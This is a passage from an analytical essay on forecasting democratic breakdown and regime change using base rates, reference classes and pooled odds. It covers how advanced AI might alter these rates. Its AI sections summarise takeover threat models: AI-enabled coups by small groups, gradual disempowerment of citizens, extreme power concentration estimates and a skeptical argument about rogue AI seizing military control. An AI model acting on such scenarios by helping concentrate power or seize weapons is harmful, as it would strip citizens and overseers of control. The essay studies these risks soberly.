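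A broad reference class gives a precise rate, but its mixture of countries may not resemble the one in question. Narrowing the class gives closer matches but leaves fewer cases, so chance can badly distort the rate. If the true risk is 2% a year, a forecaster would expect 40 events in 2,000 independent country-years, and chance would rarely push the estimated rate outside 1.4% to 2.6%. In 50 country-years, there is a 36% chance of seeing no events, which would give an estimate of zero, and a 26% chance of seeing two or more, which would give an estimate of at least 4%.

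One compromise is to start from the broad class and let the narrow one pull the estimate away as its cases accumulate:

estimated rate = (*k* + *m* × *b*) / (*n* + *m*)

Here *k* is the number of events in the narrow class, *n* is its number of country-years, *b* is the rate in the broad class, and *m* is the number of country-years of evidence the broad rate is worth. Steinhardt suggests a similar approach for events that have never happened. For the chance that George Washington would resign, a broader class of leaders would have given a more sensible starting point than the 50% from Laplace's rule.

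Suppose the broad rate is 2.2% and a narrow class has 200 country-years with no failures. If the broad rate is given the weight of *m* = 100 country-years, the estimate is 2.2/300, or 0.7%. If *m* is 500, it is 11/700, or 1.6%. A forecaster should choose a large *m* if they think the narrow class differs only trivially from the rest, and a small one if they have good reason to think the difference protects a country.

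Evidence can help forecasters choose between reference classes. In Treisman's survival models, a presidential system made no clear difference to the risk of democratic breakdown once the models accounted for income and other factors. Presidential democracies may have had more coups largely because many were poor and young. If so, the 3% class groups countries by a trait that hardly affects the risk, and the 0.3% class deserves more weight.

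### Pooling rates by their odds

A forecaster can blend rates by averaging them. The usual alternative is to take the geometric mean of their odds. An event with probability *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so a 20% chance has odds of 0.25. The forecaster converts each of the *n* rates to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the *n*th root, and converts the result back to a probability with *p* = odds/(1 + odds).

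For the two coup figures, the odds are 0.00301 and 0.03093. Their product is 0.0000931, and its square root is 0.00965, which is a probability of 0.96%. The simple average of the two probabilities is 1.65%. A forecaster can weight one class more heavily by raising each set of odds to the power of its weight, with weights that sum to one, and multiplying the results. Giving the rich-democracy class three-quarters of the weight lowers the probability to 0.54%.

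The better average depends on why the rates disagree. If one of the two classes is right and the forecaster has no idea which, the risk is equally likely to be 0.3% or 3%, and by the laws of probability the overall risk is the simple average, about 1.7%. The geometric mean, about 1%, makes more sense if both rates are noisy estimates of one true risk and each is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. Reference classes usually have both problems, so a range from 1% to 1.7% reflects the uncertainty better than either average alone.

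Pooling by odds is a problem for rare events because a single class with a rate of zero makes the pooled estimate zero. The class that excluded Trump would therefore override every other. A tiny rate can distort the estimate nearly as much. Treisman's yearly estimates for the United States on three datasets are 0.04%, 0.07% and 0.6%, and their geometric mean is about 0.12%. Adding the implausible Lexical Index figure of 1 in 5 million cuts that to 0.014%. The forecaster should replace zeros with an estimate from Laplace's rule or the formula above, and drop rates that come from a faulty model.

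The Good Judgment Project used odds to pool people's forecasts, not reference classes, and it added a further step. Its algorithm gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with good records, then usually pushed the result away from 50%. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, tested a similar method on 694,442 of the project's forecasts, although it averaged the probabilities themselves before applying the push. It did better than the more elaborate statistical models Martin tried. The push replaces the pooled probability *p* with

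*p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*)

where *a* was 1.5. The idea is that each person knows something the others don't, so the group as a whole should be more confident than its average member. Base rates don't work like that, because overlapping classes draw on the same history. Applied to the coup estimate, the formula would cut it from 0.96% to about 0.1% without any new evidence, so a forecaster pooling base rates should leave this step out.

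### What the tournaments tested

The evidence for superforecasting comes mainly from four years of tournaments between 2011 and 2015. Thousands of Good Judgment volunteers made over a million forecasts on about 500 questions, and the project beat its university rivals by a wide margin each year. Luck can't easily explain the results, because the top 2% of forecasters stayed accurate the following year instead of slipping toward the average.

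Selecting good forecasters seems to improve accuracy more than training them does. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) cites research that puts the gain at 8% to 12% from training and 25% to 40% from selecting superforecasters. The training covered decision trees, averaging and overconfidence as well as base rates, so these figures don't show how much base rates contributed.

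The tournaments also tested only forecasts made no more than about 18 months before a question closed. Mellers and colleagues report that the project's combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time. That is impressive for questions with uncertain answers, but for coups in rich democracies, always predicting no coup would be right more often.

In his earlier project, *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock asked specialists for forecasts one, three and five years ahead. They struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields, and they also struggled to beat simple extrapolation of base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Tetlock and colleagues reject the common retelling that the experts did no better than chimps throwing darts. The result is still a good reason to treat the base rate as the standard that a forecast based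 on a detailed political argument has to beat.

### Forecasts over 25 years

A few questions from that project had much longer horizons. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked for the chance that particular countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders through secession, war or negotiation. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

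Tetlock and colleagues had to choose a reference class before they could calculate a base rate. Including all 200 or so countries would have made nuclear proliferation look extremely rare, so they kept only plausible candidates, leaving out places like Iceland and Fiji. Within 25 years, 12% of the proliferation questions resolved as yes, compared with 23% of the border questions.

The table gives Brier scores averaged over all three horizons. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The last column shows the score from forecasting the overall rate for every case, though nobody could have known that rate in advance.

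| Topic | Specialists | Generalists | Overall rate for every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 | About 0.08 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 |

On proliferation, specialists had less than half the error of the base rate, while generalists had about a quarter less error than the base rate. Specialists were also more reliable when they gave high probabilities. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. On borders, both groups had about a quarter less error than the base rate, and specialist knowledge made no significant difference.

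Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the knowledge needed to build a bomb is better defined than the causes of secession. A few questions about each country, such as whether it had an active weapons program and whether it felt its survival was at risk, might reproduce most of the specialists' forecasts. The specialists knew which traits should define the class. Political scientists have no equally reliable list of traits for democratic breakdown, and their record on American democracy is mixed, so forecasts of regime change probably have more in common with forecasts of border changes.

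This study had just 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Only three countries on the list, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they concede that the period was calm. Because the answer scale went up in steps of 10 percentage points, forecasters could not enter a risk such as 3%, and 65% of all answers were zero.

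Forecasters also raised their estimates too little for longer periods. A 10% risk over five years compounds to 19% over ten and 41% over 25 if it stays constant, but most people who started at 10% or more gave longer-term estimates below the compounded figure. A forecaster can avoid this by choosing a yearly rate and calculating the risk for each period from it.

An event that experts considered unlikely can ruin their good forecasting record if it happens. Proliferation specialists gave nuclear war by 2007 a 5% chance on average, compared with 13% for the other forecasters, and scored better because no war happened. If one had happened, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 (lower is better). Many forecasters of AI and politics might likewise score well for years by giving low probabilities to upheavals that haven't yet occurred.

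### When each side picks its own class

Two people who disagree about AI can each find a reference class that supports their position and claim to be taking the outside view. For example, one might use all democracies since 1900, while the other uses societies that met a more powerful civilization.

In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo recommends that people stop using the phrase. He guesses that only about 20% of its uses involve a reference class. One commenter cited the economist Robin Hanson's comparison of AI with the arrivals of farming and industry, which people had called an outside view even though its argument is weaker than the name suggests. Kokotajlo also objects to the popular method of combining "outside" and "inside" estimates using intuitively chosen weights. He says that this is neither Tetlock's advice nor a lesson of the forecasting tournaments.

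A reviewer replied that people misuse "truth" and "entropy" too, and proposed that anyone about to use the phrase should instead say more specifically what they mean. Kokotajlo called this very sensible but stood by his stronger version. For political forecasts, the milder rule seems enough. A forecaster who can't state the class, the number of cases and the rate has an analogy rather than a base rate, though the analogy may still be worth hearing.

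People can still choose a reference class because it suits their argument, even if its rate is sound. Opposing sides can partly prevent this by agreeing on a list of classes, including each side's favorites, before anyone looks up the rates. Tetlock and colleagues recommend going further with "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents design a test together and state beforehand how far each result would change their minds.

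In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, asked 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were worried about AI how likely AI was to cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the skeptics' median forecast moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%.

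The two groups could summarize each other's arguments well, and both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The skeptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many cases of a more intelligent species, such as humans, driving less intelligent ones to extinction. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the skeptics wanted to see dangerous behavior demonstrated. The groups gave similar chances, 30% and 40%, of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, so much of their dispute was about speed.

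These starting points work like two reference classes, and more cases can't settle which one AI belongs to. Pooling the forecasts can't settle it either, because the result depends on the method. The geometric mean of odds for 0.12% and 20% is 1.7%, while the simple average is 10%. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups closer together, and one of the best they found would close only about 5% of the gap. Their question was about extinction, but forecasters could easily split along the same lines over whether AI will bring down governments.

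### AI forecasting systems in late 2026

AI systems can now do much of the routine work of finding base rates. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in August 2026 that an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. *Tetlock Among the Machines* argues that this speed lets an AI ground almost every part of a forecast in explicit base rates, where a person would have to rely on judgment. A forecaster could ask for the rate in fifty reference classes instead of four and see how much the answer depends on the choice of class.

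The best AI systems are about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

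Good Judgment, which has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The institute acknowledges this and planned a new human round for fall 2026. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, also from Good Judgment, adds that the superforecasters worked without teams and under severe time pressure. By the count in *The Copier Line* (2026), a pseudonymous forum post, none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark, including the superforecaster median, had clearly beaten the market price they received with the question. A high score on these questions may therefore show only that a forecaster stayed close to the price.

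Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters at Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a gap far too small to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot.

Forecasts of political upheaval driven by AI depend on two probabilities that these contests mostly leave out, the chance that AI advances far enough to cause a shock and the chance of upheaval if it does. On the first, Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters keep underestimating AI progress. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. The second is a conditional question. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute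 tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers he spoke to thought the systems had since improved but were still behind the top superforecasters.

None of these tests measures accuracy on rare political events as a separate category. Some tournaments include such questions, and Metaculus asked in 2025 whether Thailand would have a military coup before that September. But typical questions in *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. The closest test on regimes is *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), which scored language models on questions about an unfolding conflict. Their forecasts missed by an average of 33 percentage points on political signaling and regime dynamics, compared with 21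 on economic effects. Always answering 50% would miss by 50 points. The questions covered one crisis over short periods, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts of yearly risk in a stable country.

A proper test would need many questions. In the spring contest, the professionals and the bots competed on 99. If all 99 had been about events with a 1% chance, there would have been a 37% chance that none of them happened. In that case, a forecaster who answered zero every time would have had a perfect score.

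## Adjusting the rate for what AI changes

Skilled forecasters adjust a base rate to fit the details of a case, but they usually assume that the causes behind the rate still operate. For example, eighteenth-century records give a fairly accurate death rate for smallpox, but that rate wouldn't apply to a vaccinated population.

Before using a past rate in a forecast about AI, a forecaster needs to identify what produced that rate and consider whether AI would change it. Old, rich democracies have had almost no military coups. If the reason is that soldiers refuse to take part, the low rate will last only as long as armies depend on soldiers. If the reason is that everyone with influence has too much to lose from a coup, as Kaufman suggests, a more automated army may not matter much. Both explanations fit the record equally well, but they support different forecasts for a country that automates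 its army.

### Coups that need fewer people

Taking or keeping power has required the cooperation of many people, who sometimes refuse, as the Serbian police did in 2000. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this need. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials and obeyed whoever controlled them, a small group could take or keep power without broad support.

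Davidson explained the argument in episode 46 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2025). He accepts that mature democracies have been robust to military coups, but thinks they have recently looked much less robust to takeovers by elected leaders. Such a leader has to hold a coalition together by finding justifications its members can accept. A leader with obedient AI systems could do without much of the coalition.

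Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, a number he called "very made up". He considered several of the necessary developments fairly likely but was less sure of two steps, roughly that someone attempts a coup before adequate safeguards exist and that the attempt works. He suggested each might have a chance of about 40%. Multiplying them gives 16%, so the other developments would need a combined chance of about 63% to bring the total down to 10%. If each step had a 30% chance, the product would be 9%, and at 50% it would be 25%. Davidson also wondered whether the total should be higher, since a company or a government could attempt a coup. He gave no time limit, so a forecaster can't compare his 10% directly with a risk per decade.

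AI could also make autocrats less secure. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that machines can only simulate loyalty to a nation or party, and that automation would leave a dictator with more redundant and disaffected citizens. The point about loyalty seems overstated, because a dictator needs soldiers to obey and may not care what they feel. But a dictator who relies on machines has to worry about whether they work reliably and who else can change their instructions. So for dictatorships, even whether to raise or lower the rate is uncertain.

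### Is democracy normal for a state?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, applies the mechanism test to the whole history of states. States are about 5,000 years old, but democracy has been common among them for only about 200 years. Some small Greek states came close to democracy for a couple of centuries and then lost it. Other social trends have reversed after a similar time. Witch-hunting took off in Europe in the early sixteenth century and had nearly vanished by the early eighteenth. Christianity and Islam, however, have lasted far longer. Assuming that people and states still exist in a thousand years, Garfinkel estimates about an 80% chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies then.

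A simple rule gives almost the same answer. If all we know about a trend is that it has lasted *T* years, and we are equally likely to be observing it at any point in its life, the chance that it ends within the next *t* years is *t*/(*T* + *t*). For a 200-year-old trend, that is 83% over the next thousand years but only 5% over the next ten. A forecaster can therefore be very pessimistic about democracy's distant future without expecting much change by 2036.

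Garfinkel worries sooner because of a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that elites accept democracy when they have less to fear from letting people vote and more to fear from refusing. Voters can divide up a landowner's estate, but dividing a car factory would wreck it, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Industry also brought workers together in cities, where they could form threatening crowds, and its early stages coincided with mass armies that depended on those workers.

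Full automation would undo much of this. Strikes and draft refusal would lose their force. Many people might live on welfare payments, and the wealthy would gain nothing from paying to educate them. Garfinkel suggests that democracy may flourish only in the period between industrialization and widespread automation.

One objection is that Garfinkel uses the wrong reference class. Reichenbach's advice to take the narrowest class with reliable statistics would favor industrial states, among which democracy is common. Widening the class to all human societies also makes democracy look less unusual, because many hunter-gatherer bands are thought to have made decisions by consensus. (Recent research suggests that such societies were more varied and less equal than anthropologists used to think.)

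Industrial states are the better reference class for today's countries, but the objection doesn't resolve Garfinkel's worry about full automation. A state that no longer needed workers or soldiers would lack the features that, on this theory, made industrial states democratic. It wouldn't clearly belong with ancient kingdoms either, since those needed farmers.

Some preindustrial evidence supports the idea that rulers share power when they need consent. According to a Cato Institute review of David Stasavage's work, early democracy was common in small societies where people could leave and the ruler had no bureaucracy to help collect taxes. It tended to fail where crops were easy to monitor and tax, or where a conqueror could take over an existing bureaucracy. AI could give a modern ruler something like a very capable bureaucracy.

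In *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), von Knebel reviews the main explanations for democracy's success and asks what automation would do to each. The table lists five of these explanations.

| What may have helped democracy | How it helped | What automation might do |
|---|---|---|
| Mass armies | Rulers extended the vote in return for military service and war taxes | Reduce the need for soldiers |
| Educated workers | Elites gained from having a skilled population | Reduce the need for skilled workers |
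| Growth and greater equality | The rich had less to fear from redistribution | Speed up growth, but perhaps widen inequality |
| Fear of revolt | Elites gave people the vote to avoid being overthrown | Make revolts easier to suppress, unless citizens also get autonomous weapons |
| Better use of information | Democracies adapted faster than centrally planned states | Help autocrats process far more information |

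Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was a main cause, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. For the other four possible causes, the review gives reasons to expect that automation would weaken democracy.

The near-unanimity means less because the review largely excludes past experience of political pluralism and the influence of democratic neighbors, on the grounds that they are less central and harder to change. But long experience of democracy is associated with lower risk in Treisman's models, and AI can't change that history. Testing mainly the mechanisms that AI threatens will make the historical rate look less relevant than it is.

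### Losing influence without a coup

Citizens could also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve people partly because they depend on them for taxes, staff and everyday compliance with the law. This dependence may give citizens more control over government than elections do, though it is less visible.

As AI takes over the work, each change might look like an improvement, such as less crime, faster public services or higher tax revenue. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them. Protests have less effect because the state no longer needs the protesters' cooperation. State support for people who have lost their jobs can make things worse, because it gives the state economic leverage over them just as they lose theirs over the state.

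Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with states that live on oil revenue, and so does *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing the use of AI. The comparison only partly supports their argument, because Wright and colleagues found that oil income protected dictators from rival autocrats but did not make a transition to democracy less likely.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account contains plenty of feedback that speeds up the loss of influence and none that slows it down. People who are losing power usually notice, organize and fight back. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people wouldn't stop the process because pressures in the economy, culture and politics would reinforce one another. That explains why resistance might fail, as the Swing riots by English farm laborers did, but not why there would be so little of it.

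Jedlička adds that the expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, much as a rumor can start a run on a healthy bank. If so, a forecaster should lower the probability of a quiet loss of influence and raise that of open conflict, possibly sooner. Jedlička gives no probabilities and uses historical analogies mainly to suggest what could happen, so the size of either adjustment is a guess.

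A quiet loss of voters' influence would also be easy to miss. A country could hold fair elections, keep its courts open and stay above V-Dem's threshold for democracy while its voters mattered less every year. The question "Will this country's democracy break down by 2036?" would then resolve as no. Forecasters who care about this loss need a separate question about something measurable, such as the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on people's work.

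### When economic growth gives false reassurance

Suppose AI doubles a country's output per person in ten years while workers' pay stays flat. In Treisman's Polity model, doubling income lowers the risk of democratic breakdown by about 35%. Applying that effect would cut the updated American estimate from 2.5% over a decade to about 1.6%, even as workers lost the leverage that may have protected democracy.

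The model can't detect this problem because wealth and the need for workers have usually gone together. As with income and state capacity, the data can't show which of the two matters. Kulveit and colleagues note that labor's share of American output has stayed near 60% for over a century. Oil states are the exception, but many of them were never democracies, so they add little to a model of how democracies fail. Treisman may well be right that countries' economic traits explain recent backsliding, but those traits could still be poor predictors once machines produce most of the wealth.

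Von Knebel gives two more reasons for caution. Economic growth has accompanied democratization mainly where owners could move their capital abroad, which limited how heavily voters could tax them. Researchers disagree about whether data and computing power are mobile in this way or tied to one place, like oil. Von Knebel also cites Boese and colleagues' finding that economic development protects democracies from entering decline but not from breaking down once decline has begun. V-Dem lists the United States as already in decline, so an AI boom might come too late to protect its democracy.

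Forecasters can partly correct for this by putting typical household earnings into the model instead of output per person. In the example, earnings haven't changed, so the estimate stays at 2.5%. This removes the false reassurance but doesn't account for the workers' lost leverage, which the forecaster has to judge separately. Growth could still lower the risk, particularly if governments shared the gains widely enough that few people wanted to overturn the system.

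### Torges's estimate of extreme power concentration

Forecasters who expect the old mechanisms to fail can try to estimate the risk of upheaval from the ways it could happen. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, Torges (2026) listed routes by which a small group could use AI to take control of humanity's long-run future, and gave each a probability. The total probability of control by a group of fewer than 25 people whom nobody could remove is about 23%.

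This estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives by 2100. It also assumes that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. More than half of the risk comes from scenarios that involve a head of government. The two most likely are that an autocracy gains a lead over the democracies in AI, and that a democratic leader allies with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting without a government account for only about 8 percentage points, because their own government could usually notice and stop them.

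Torges set a probability range for each route using intuition and a simple model, whose inputs were also intuitive estimates, and then added up the midpoints. Adding is reasonable if only one group can end up in control, but the midpoint of a wide range can be too high. For the autocracy route, the range is 2% to 10%, which has a midpoint of 6% and a geometric mean of 4.5%. If the top of every range were five times the bottom, as it is for this route, using geometric means would lower the total from 23% to about 17%. Torges says the total could reasonably be a few points lower.

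Torges's estimate of a 70% chance that some country gains a decisive advantage over all others affects nearly every route. If that chance were 50%, the total would fall from 23% to about 16%. The 23% also assumes that superintelligence arrives and alignment is solved, so an ordinary forecast has to multiply it by the chance that both happen. If, for example, superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century and alignment then has a 50% chance of being solved, the 23% contributes about 9 percentage points to the forecast. That figure leaves out worlds where alignment fails.

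Forecasts anchored on history start much lower. No small group has controlled the whole world in about 5,000 years of states, so Laplace's rule gives about 0.02% a year, or 1.5% by 2100. The mechanism test also weakens this reassuring estimate, because for most of that time no army could have reached every continent, so those years are weak evidence about what AI could make possible.

A forecaster also can't compare the 23% directly with Treisman's estimates. An autocracy could overtake the democracies without changing its own regime. And if an American president ended democracy at home, Treisman would count it as a breakdown even if the president didn't control the future of humanity. Davidson's 10% is closer to a national forecast, but it doesn't independently support Torges's estimate. Torges draws on the same report about AI-enabled coups and published the estimate in the newsletter of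 Forethought, where Davidson works.

### The case that seizing power is hard

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) doubts that armed forces will hand over enough control for AI to seize power. The American military has more than 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People guard and operate most of its equipment, which is generally not connected to the internet. Even the drones described as AI-enabled need crews to launch them.

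Steckler, a former company commander, also points out that the military replaces old technology slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns had made them obsolete. The Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command systems until 2019. Steckler thinks any one obstacle could be overcome, but considers it unlikely that all of them will be.

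His argument is about rogue AI, which would have to take control of weapons from their owners. A head of government already commands the army, so that part of the argument doesn't apply to human plotters. The evidence about slow replacement does apply, because people who still operate the equipment can refuse an order. This evidence is less reassuring about police surveillance, because governments can buy software without rebuilding an army.

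The argument from many obstacles also depends on how the forecaster divides them into steps. Five steps with a 50% chance each give a combined probability of about 3%, while five with an 80% chance each give about 33%. The steps are probably related, since a government that skips one safeguard is more likely to skip the next, so each step needs a probability that assumes the earlier ones have happened. Davidson named two doubtful steps and arrived at 10%, while Steckler describes a long series of obstacles. Part of their disagreement may come from how they count the steps.

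### Mixing the old rate with a new one

A forecaster who isn't sure whether the old mechanism will survive can use a weighted average:

risk = (1 − *w*) × historical risk + *w* × risk under new conditions

The weight *w* is the probability that AI removes the mechanism behind the historical rate during the forecast period. The arithmetic is the same as in the shock formula, but for that formula forecasters had some data from past shocks. They have no past cases from which to measure the risk under the new conditions, so they have to estimate it by judgment.

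The table uses the updated American estimate of 2.5% over a decade as the historical risk.

| Weight *w* | New risk is 5% | New risk is 20% | New risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 3.4% | 4.9% |
| 20% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 12% |
| 50% | 3.8% | 11% | 26% |

With a new risk of 20%, raising *w* from 5% to 50% more than triples the forecast. Changing the historical rate matters much less. If *w* is 20%, replacing the 2.5% with Treisman's original 0.7% lowers the forecast only from 6.0% to 4.6%. At a *w* of 50%, the historical rate contributes only about one percentage point of the 11% forecast, and choosing carefully between Polity and V-Dem would improve only that part.

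The risk under new conditions matters about as much as *w*, because the formula multiplies the two. If the risk under new conditions is close to the historical risk, *w* makes almost no difference. Two people can agree on a forecast of about 12% for different reasons, with one expecting a moderate danger with high probability and the other a severe danger with low probability. They should publish both inputs so that others can see where they disagree.

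AI could raise or lower the risk that a dictatorship collapses. Frantz and colleagues report a collapse rate of 3.7% a year, which gives about 31% over a decade. With a *w* of 30%, the forecast falls to about 25% if AI cuts the ten-year risk to 10%, but rises to about 35% if disaffected workers and unreliable machines raise that risk to 45%.

### What should determine the weight

The weight depends first on when sufficiently capable AI arrives, and published estimates vary widely. Garfinkel cited a survey in which the average AI researcher expected machines to be able to do everything people can within about 150 years, while von Knebel considers large-scale automation particularly likely in the next five to ten. The survey is old, and Alexander notes that AI has since advanced faster than top forecasters expected, so the earlier dates deserve more weight. Whether such AI will arrive in time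 is still very uncertain for forecasts to 2036, but hardly disputed for forecasts to 2100, even among the skeptics that Rosenberg and colleagues studied.

Capable AI must also replace the people whose cooperation mattered, and nothing else must do their job of refusing. Davidson suggests that developers could sell AI systems with guardrails against use in a coup. If an automated army reliably rejected unlawful orders, it would preserve the old protection in a new form. The weight is then

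*w* = P(AI arrives) × P(it replaces people | it arrives) × P(no substitute safeguard | it replaces people)

Suppose these are 70%, 40% and 50% for the American armed forces by 2036. Multiplying them gives a weight of 14%, and if the new risk is 20%, the forecast is about 5%.

Even that is too high if the change comes late. A risk of 20% over ten years is about 6.5% over three. If machines replaced soldiers only in the last three years of the decade, the ten-year risk in that scenario would be about 8%, including the seven years at the old rate, and the overall forecast would be about 3.3%. Steckler's evidence about slow procurement matters most here, because a delay of a few years removes much of the extra risk from a ten-year forecast even if it doesn't reduce the risk afterwards.

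The weight should vary with the kind of upheaval. Beraja and colleagues report that police forces in China that bought facial recognition already hire fewer officers, so the weight should be higher for protests in a well-equipped dictatorship than for a military coup in a democracy.

The American decline in 2025 is poor evidence for a high weight, because people still staffed the courts, the civil service and the army when it happened. It belongs in the historical risk, and the updated estimate already includes it there. Better evidence would be a fall in labor's share of output well below 60%, or a government giving AI systems jobs in which people could previously refuse orders. Either would be a reason to raise the weight, even before any country's democracy score changes.

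## Estimating how long an entrenched regime would last

A forecast of how likely democracy is to end leaves out how long the regime that replaces it would last. Suppose a democracy has a 0.5% chance of breaking down each year. If the dictatorships that replace it last eight years on average, the country will spend about 4% of its time under dictatorship in the long run. If they last 80 years, it will spend about 29%. AI could therefore do great harm by making dictatorships harder to remove, even if the rate of breakdown stayed the same.

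### Lifespans of modern dictatorships

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) introduced the best-known dataset on how long autocracies last, covering 280 regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. A regime can outlast its leader, as Egypt's did when Hosni Mubarak replaced the assassinated Anwar Sadat. It can also end without any move to democracy, as the Shah's did when clerics took over Iran in 1979.

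The median autocratic regime lasted 14 years, and more than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy. An unbroken stretch of autocracy, which may contain several regimes, had a median of 23 or 28 years, depending on which dataset is used to classify countries as democratic. A forecaster should therefore use the 14-year figure to estimate whether a regime will survive, and the longer figures to estimate whether a country will stay undemocratic.

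The dataset sorts regimes by who controls policy, appointments and the security forces, extending a scheme Geddes proposed in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (1999).

| Type | Who rules | Median life | How it usually ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | Officers who can constrain the leader | 8 years | Elections or a negotiated exit, more often than not followed by democracy |
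| Personalist | One dominant leader, military or civilian | 8 years | Force, in more than 80% of cases |
| Dominant-party | A ruling party | About 23 years | Force, in more than 60% of cases |
| Monarchy | A royal family | About 23 years | Seldom ends, but usually by force when it does |

Despite controlling the armed forces, military regimes fail at a rate of about 13% a year, compared with 2% for monarchies. At those rates, a military regime has a 25% chance of lasting a decade and a monarchy 82%. In *Military Rule*, Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014) trace part of this weakness to officers' concern for the unity of the armed forces. When politics starts to split the army, officers may prefer to negotiate a return to the barracks.

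After leaving power, 69% of personalist rulers faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37% of dominant-party leaders. That risk gives personalist rulers a reason to refuse negotiations and their opponents a reason to use force. Fewer than one in five forced regime endings led to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of unforced ones.

Parties seem to help dictators survive. *Military Rule* reports that regimes whose military founders later created a party lasted three times as long, on average, as those without one. Some of that difference may be because leaders who were already secure had time to build a party. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *Why Dictatorships Fall*, report that military-led regimes also last longer when power becomes concentrated in one person, so an organization such as a party isn't the only thing that can help such a regime last.

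Some of the longest-lived party regimes began in revolutions. In *Revolution and Dictatorship*, Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue that attempts to remake society by force provoke war or counterrevolution, and that the regimes that survive emerge with a united elite, a loyal army and few independent groups that could organize opposition. The Soviet Union, China and Cuba are examples. The Khmer Rouge also tried to remake society but held power in Cambodia for less than four years. A forecaster doesn't yet know whether a new revolutionary regime will survive its first war.

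The AI-enabled coup that Davidson describes would probably create a personalist regime, since very few people would share power. Such regimes have a median life of eight years. That figure may be too low here, because personalist rulers mostly fall when armed people turn on them, and machines would have replaced many of those people. If a ruling party used AI to watch its own members and the public, the dominant-party class would be a better match. Its median lifespan is nearly three times as long, before any adjustment for AI.

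### Regimes that are still in power

China's Communist regime dates from 1949. At the end of 2026, we know only that its lifespan is at least 77 years. Statisticians call a case like this right-censored because the observations stop before the regime ends.

Leaving out regimes that are still in power makes regimes look short-lived, and so does treating them as if they ended today. Suppose six of ten hypothetical regimes have ended, after a combined 60 years in power, and the other four are still in power after 40 years each. The six lasted 10 years on average. Treating the other four as if they ended today gives an average of 22 years for all ten. The correct method is to divide the number of endings by all the years in which a regime could have ended. This gives 6/220, or a hazard of 2.7% a year, which implies an average life of about 37 years if the hazard stays constant.

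The same mistake is easy to make with real data. Geddes and colleagues' dataset has 280 regimes and 4,587 country-years. Dividing regimes by country-years gives a hazard of 6.1% a year, but that would be right only if every regime had ended by 2010. If 60 of them were still in power, the rate would be 4.8%. The error is largest for the most durable kinds of regime, which matter most for a forecast of entrenchment, because a larger share of them are still in power when the data end.

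### Whether states weaken with age

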